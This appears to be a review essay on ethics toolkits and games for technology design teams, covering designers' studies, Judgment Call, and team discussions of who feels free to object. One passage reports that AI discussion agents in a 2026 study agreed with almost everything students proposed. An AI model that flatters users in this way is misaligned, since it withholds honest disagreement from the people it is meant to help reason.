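The first version was a website with a seven-point slider on every card and no map. Thirty designers watched videos of it and rated its usefulness 6.47 out of 7 on average, but their likelihood of adopting it only 5.57. Twenty-six were put off by having to leave their usual software, and 21 questioned the sliders. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6, and expected to waste time trying to justify a score and then skip the slider. None of the designers had used the toolkit, so the ratings are first impressions, but their objections were specific enough to act on.

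Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard where many designers already sketch ideas together. They removed the sliders and added the map. They left the word "evaluate" out of the instructions because participants had said that scoring ideas would inhibit discussion.

### How a pairing can change a design

One of the 12 designers who tried the new version normally worked on games. For a product to support students' well-being, the designer sketched a feature that would detect stress and automatically suggest a break. Placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card made the designer see the feature as taking away the student's choice "in the name of helping them". The designer then restructured the whole concept.

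Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues don't describe the new concept, but we can imagine some possibilities. The designer might draw a map with autonomy on one axis and well-being on the other. The original feature scores well on well-being and badly on autonomy. A version that does nothing until the student opens it respects autonomy, but it may never reach a student too stressed to think of opening it. In a third version, students choose on Sunday when the app may interrupt them that week, and can override that choice the night before an exam. This version no longer needs to detect stress, so the company could stop monitoring how students type or how late they work. The pairing would then have changed what data the product collects, which matters more than the wording of a notification.

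A colleague could object that students were always free to ignore a suggestion, or that the students who most need a break won't set limits on Sunday. The map doesn't resolve either objection, and a designer can drag the third version to the best corner and treat the conflict as solved. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge that two axes oversimplify such conflicts, and they intend the map to start a discussion. But the designers in their sessions worked alone, with no colleague to disagree with them.

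### What the designers did and what they said

Each session lasted about 90 minutes, half of it spent designing. The designers explained their thinking as they worked, as if to a new teammate, and an interview followed.

The best evidence is that designers changed their designs while the researchers watched. A design strategist had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood. While using the map, the strategist wondered whether people who each see a different neighbourhood are living together or separately, and added a shared feed with no algorithm. Hardly any other study of these tools has recorded explicit reasoning about values followed by a change to the design. Designers in other sessions often revised or dropped automated features, and 11 of the 12 came up with specific features to support a value only after using the cards.

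It is less clear that the cards caused these changes, because the written briefs also named values. The student brief mentioned autonomy, empathy and well-being, and the neighbourhood brief mentioned cultural sensitivity, inclusivity and trustworthiness. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues describe four designers' changes in detail, and three of those changes involved a value from the designer's own brief. In the fourth case, the cards seem to have contributed something the brief did not. A design lead had spent 15 minutes on features such as a "study buddy" before two cards, on human oversight and on effects over time, prompted the designer to consider how months of use would affect a student's state of mind.

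Designers who used a harm card in the first ten minutes averaged 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who used one later. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as a sign that timing matters. But the designers chose when to pick up the cards, and those who started early had more time left to revise. Also, neither average is possible for a group of 12 or fewer people if each person made a whole number of revisions. The researchers may have counted revisions another way, but they don't explain how.

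The designers' comments about the toolkit are weaker evidence. Several said it had "forced" them to confront something, and one said that its parts worked only in combination. They were speaking to the researcher who had directed the toolkit's design and also led the analysis. One planned question was what the toolkit offered that felt "genuinely different" from others.

The study had no comparison group working on the same briefs without the toolkit or with the Envisioning Cards. There seems to be no published follow-up, but the study only appeared in June 2026. It is unknown whether any of the 12 designers used the cards again on a real project.

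### Judgment Call

A game can assign the two sides of an argument to different people, so that one designer doesn't have to supply both. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents a game that Microsoft developed for product teams. According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a short online guide, a team picks a product and lists the people it affects directly, the people it affects indirectly and those it excludes. Each player then draws cards that specify a star rating, one of these people and one of Microsoft's ethical principles, such as fairness or reliability. The player writes a review of the product as that person, and the team discusses the problems raised and how to solve them.

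A player on the hospital team might draw cards for a two-star rating, a clinic receptionist and reliability, and write this review: "It finds people we would have missed, but nobody warned us about 60 extra appointments, and I have to tell callers there's nothing until March." Because the rating comes from a card, an engineer who is proud of the system may have to write a bad review, and a sceptic may have to write a good one. Neither has to present the opinion as their own. The review is still only what an engineer imagines a receptionist would say, and Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* cautions that the game does not replace research with users.

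In the most recent test of the game, reported in *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an online version in which groups of three students played with three AI agents. One agent emphasised care for marginalised people, another duties and principles, and the third practicality. A fourth agent ran the discussion. The 45 students, all studying science or engineering, discussed a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. Afterwards they rated themselves higher on both awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about consequences, with a somewhat larger gain in awareness. The study had no comparison group, and self-ratings on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions" measure confidence more than ability.

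The students' complaints are more informative. Students said the agents accepted almost everything they proposed, so there was little to argue against. One student said the group talked only about opinions, not the reasoning behind them. Another found that taking turns was good for covering many ideas but made it hard to explore any in depth. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and newer models might argue better if instructed to.

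Shilton, Heidenblad and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier game in *Role-Playing Computer Ethics*. They turned Shilton's research on values levers into a role-play and then a board game about a health app. Players decide together what data the app will collect and who will receive it. Each decision raises or lowers their "developer time" and "user trust", and they lose if either runs out. Each player also has a secret goal that conflicts with the others'. The game is closer to a real project than an open discussion is, because protecting users takes time that the team could spend on something else.

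Shilton and colleagues tried to measure whether the role-play made students better at recognising ethical issues, but the students scored so highly beforehand that there was no room to improve. The researchers instead asked players whether they found the game interesting and relevant. About two-thirds of 224 students said the board game had helped them think more about ethical issues. Only eight professionals answered the survey. The high initial scores suggest that these students did not need a tool to make them aware of ethical issues, but the researchers did not measure whether the game improved the students' decisions.

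### Who feels free to object

Students playing a game have no manager present and no product to defend. Widder and colleagues (2024) asked what gives people in real teams a "license to critique", the freedom to raise concerns that a standard doesn't list. The 16 participants, from three company teams and an activist group, played *What Could Go Wrong?* rather than Judgment Call. Players combine a card describing a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with one describing a user or an event, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss what might happen.

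Seniority, gender and technical background affected who felt free to object. One very senior employee said, "I talk about anything," but admitted they had perhaps been more cautious when younger. A woman on the same team had been told she was too negative and was trying to voice only the disagreements she felt most strongly about. She was not an engineer, and said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was her own. Even in the activist group, one member said she would feel uncomfortable raising criticisms with AI developers.

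Colleagues could also dismiss a concern by treating it as outside the team's "scope". A hospital team might say that clinic staffing is out of scope for the people building the model. That may be true, but the extra appointments will still need staff. Widder and colleagues call this a soft way of dismissing criticism, because nobody has to claim that the concern is wrong.

The game loosened some of these limits. A card reading "random crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it to them, although they worked on physical systems together and often discussed safety. The woman who had been told she was too negative was on the same team, which was developing AI to observe and assist factory workers. She had avoided discussing job losses with some colleagues because she assumed they weren't interested. After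 hearing them speculate during the game, she was less sure.

There is little sign that this openness carries over to real products. An employee whose team reviewed the ethics of her company's products said that people in earlier training had talked freely about imaginary cases. When the discussion turned to their own projects, they became defensive and stopped looking for everything that could go wrong. Ballard and colleagues consider fictional cases useful because they deflect blame. But using a fictional case also makes the discussion easy to ignore afterwards, because nobody has agreed to change anything.

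Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find allies. One player said the session had shown her "who my allies are in this fight". Both conclusions rest on what players said in interviews, since the researchers did not follow the teams to see whether the allies later acted together or whether a design changed. The company teams had also discussed AI ethics before, and at least one of them reviewed ethics as part of its job, so people on an ordinary product team might feel less free to object.

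### Friction and fit

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues built their toolkit around "productive friction", difficulty added deliberately to slow people down so that they think. This seems to contradict what practitioners keep asking for. Participants in the 2020 checklist study and most of the designers in the 2026 survey wanted a tool that fitted into their existing work.

The evidence that friction improves reasoning is suggestive at best. Some designers stopped, felt uncomfortable and changed their plans when two cards conflicted. The students who missed having opponents thought more resistance would have made them think harder. But no study has compared a tool that makes people confront a conflict with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Researchers could do this by giving designers the same cards and whiteboard, then having half read the cards one at a time and half place them in conflicting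 pairs.

A tool isn't useful just because it is difficult to use. The sliders, for example, slowed designers down, but made them think about the difference between a 5 and a 6. Opening a separate website also slows designers down, and it teaches them nothing about values. The autonomy card took time too, but its user spent that time deciding who should choose when a student takes a break.

Moving the cards into FigJam made them easy to find, but choosing between values still took effort. The pause points in the 2020 checklist could also combine easy access with careful thought if the team had to give a written reason for its most disputed item. An imaginary product also makes it easier for people to speak, but the vivid stories of harm in the earlier experiment concerned practitioners' own systems and still made them think of new harms. A team might therefore begin with an invented case and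 then, in the same meeting, list which of that case's problems could occur in its own product.

The two aims conflict because, however convenient the cards are, an hour spent arguing about autonomy takes time away from the product. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues set time aside for their sessions, and they accept that people with a tight deadline may find the same friction a burden. They also suggest that it may work differently for engineers and product managers, whose jobs often reward speed. A busy team may scroll past a card on a whiteboard. Making people stop requires someone with the authority to hold up the work, and then the tool no longer fits smoothly into it.
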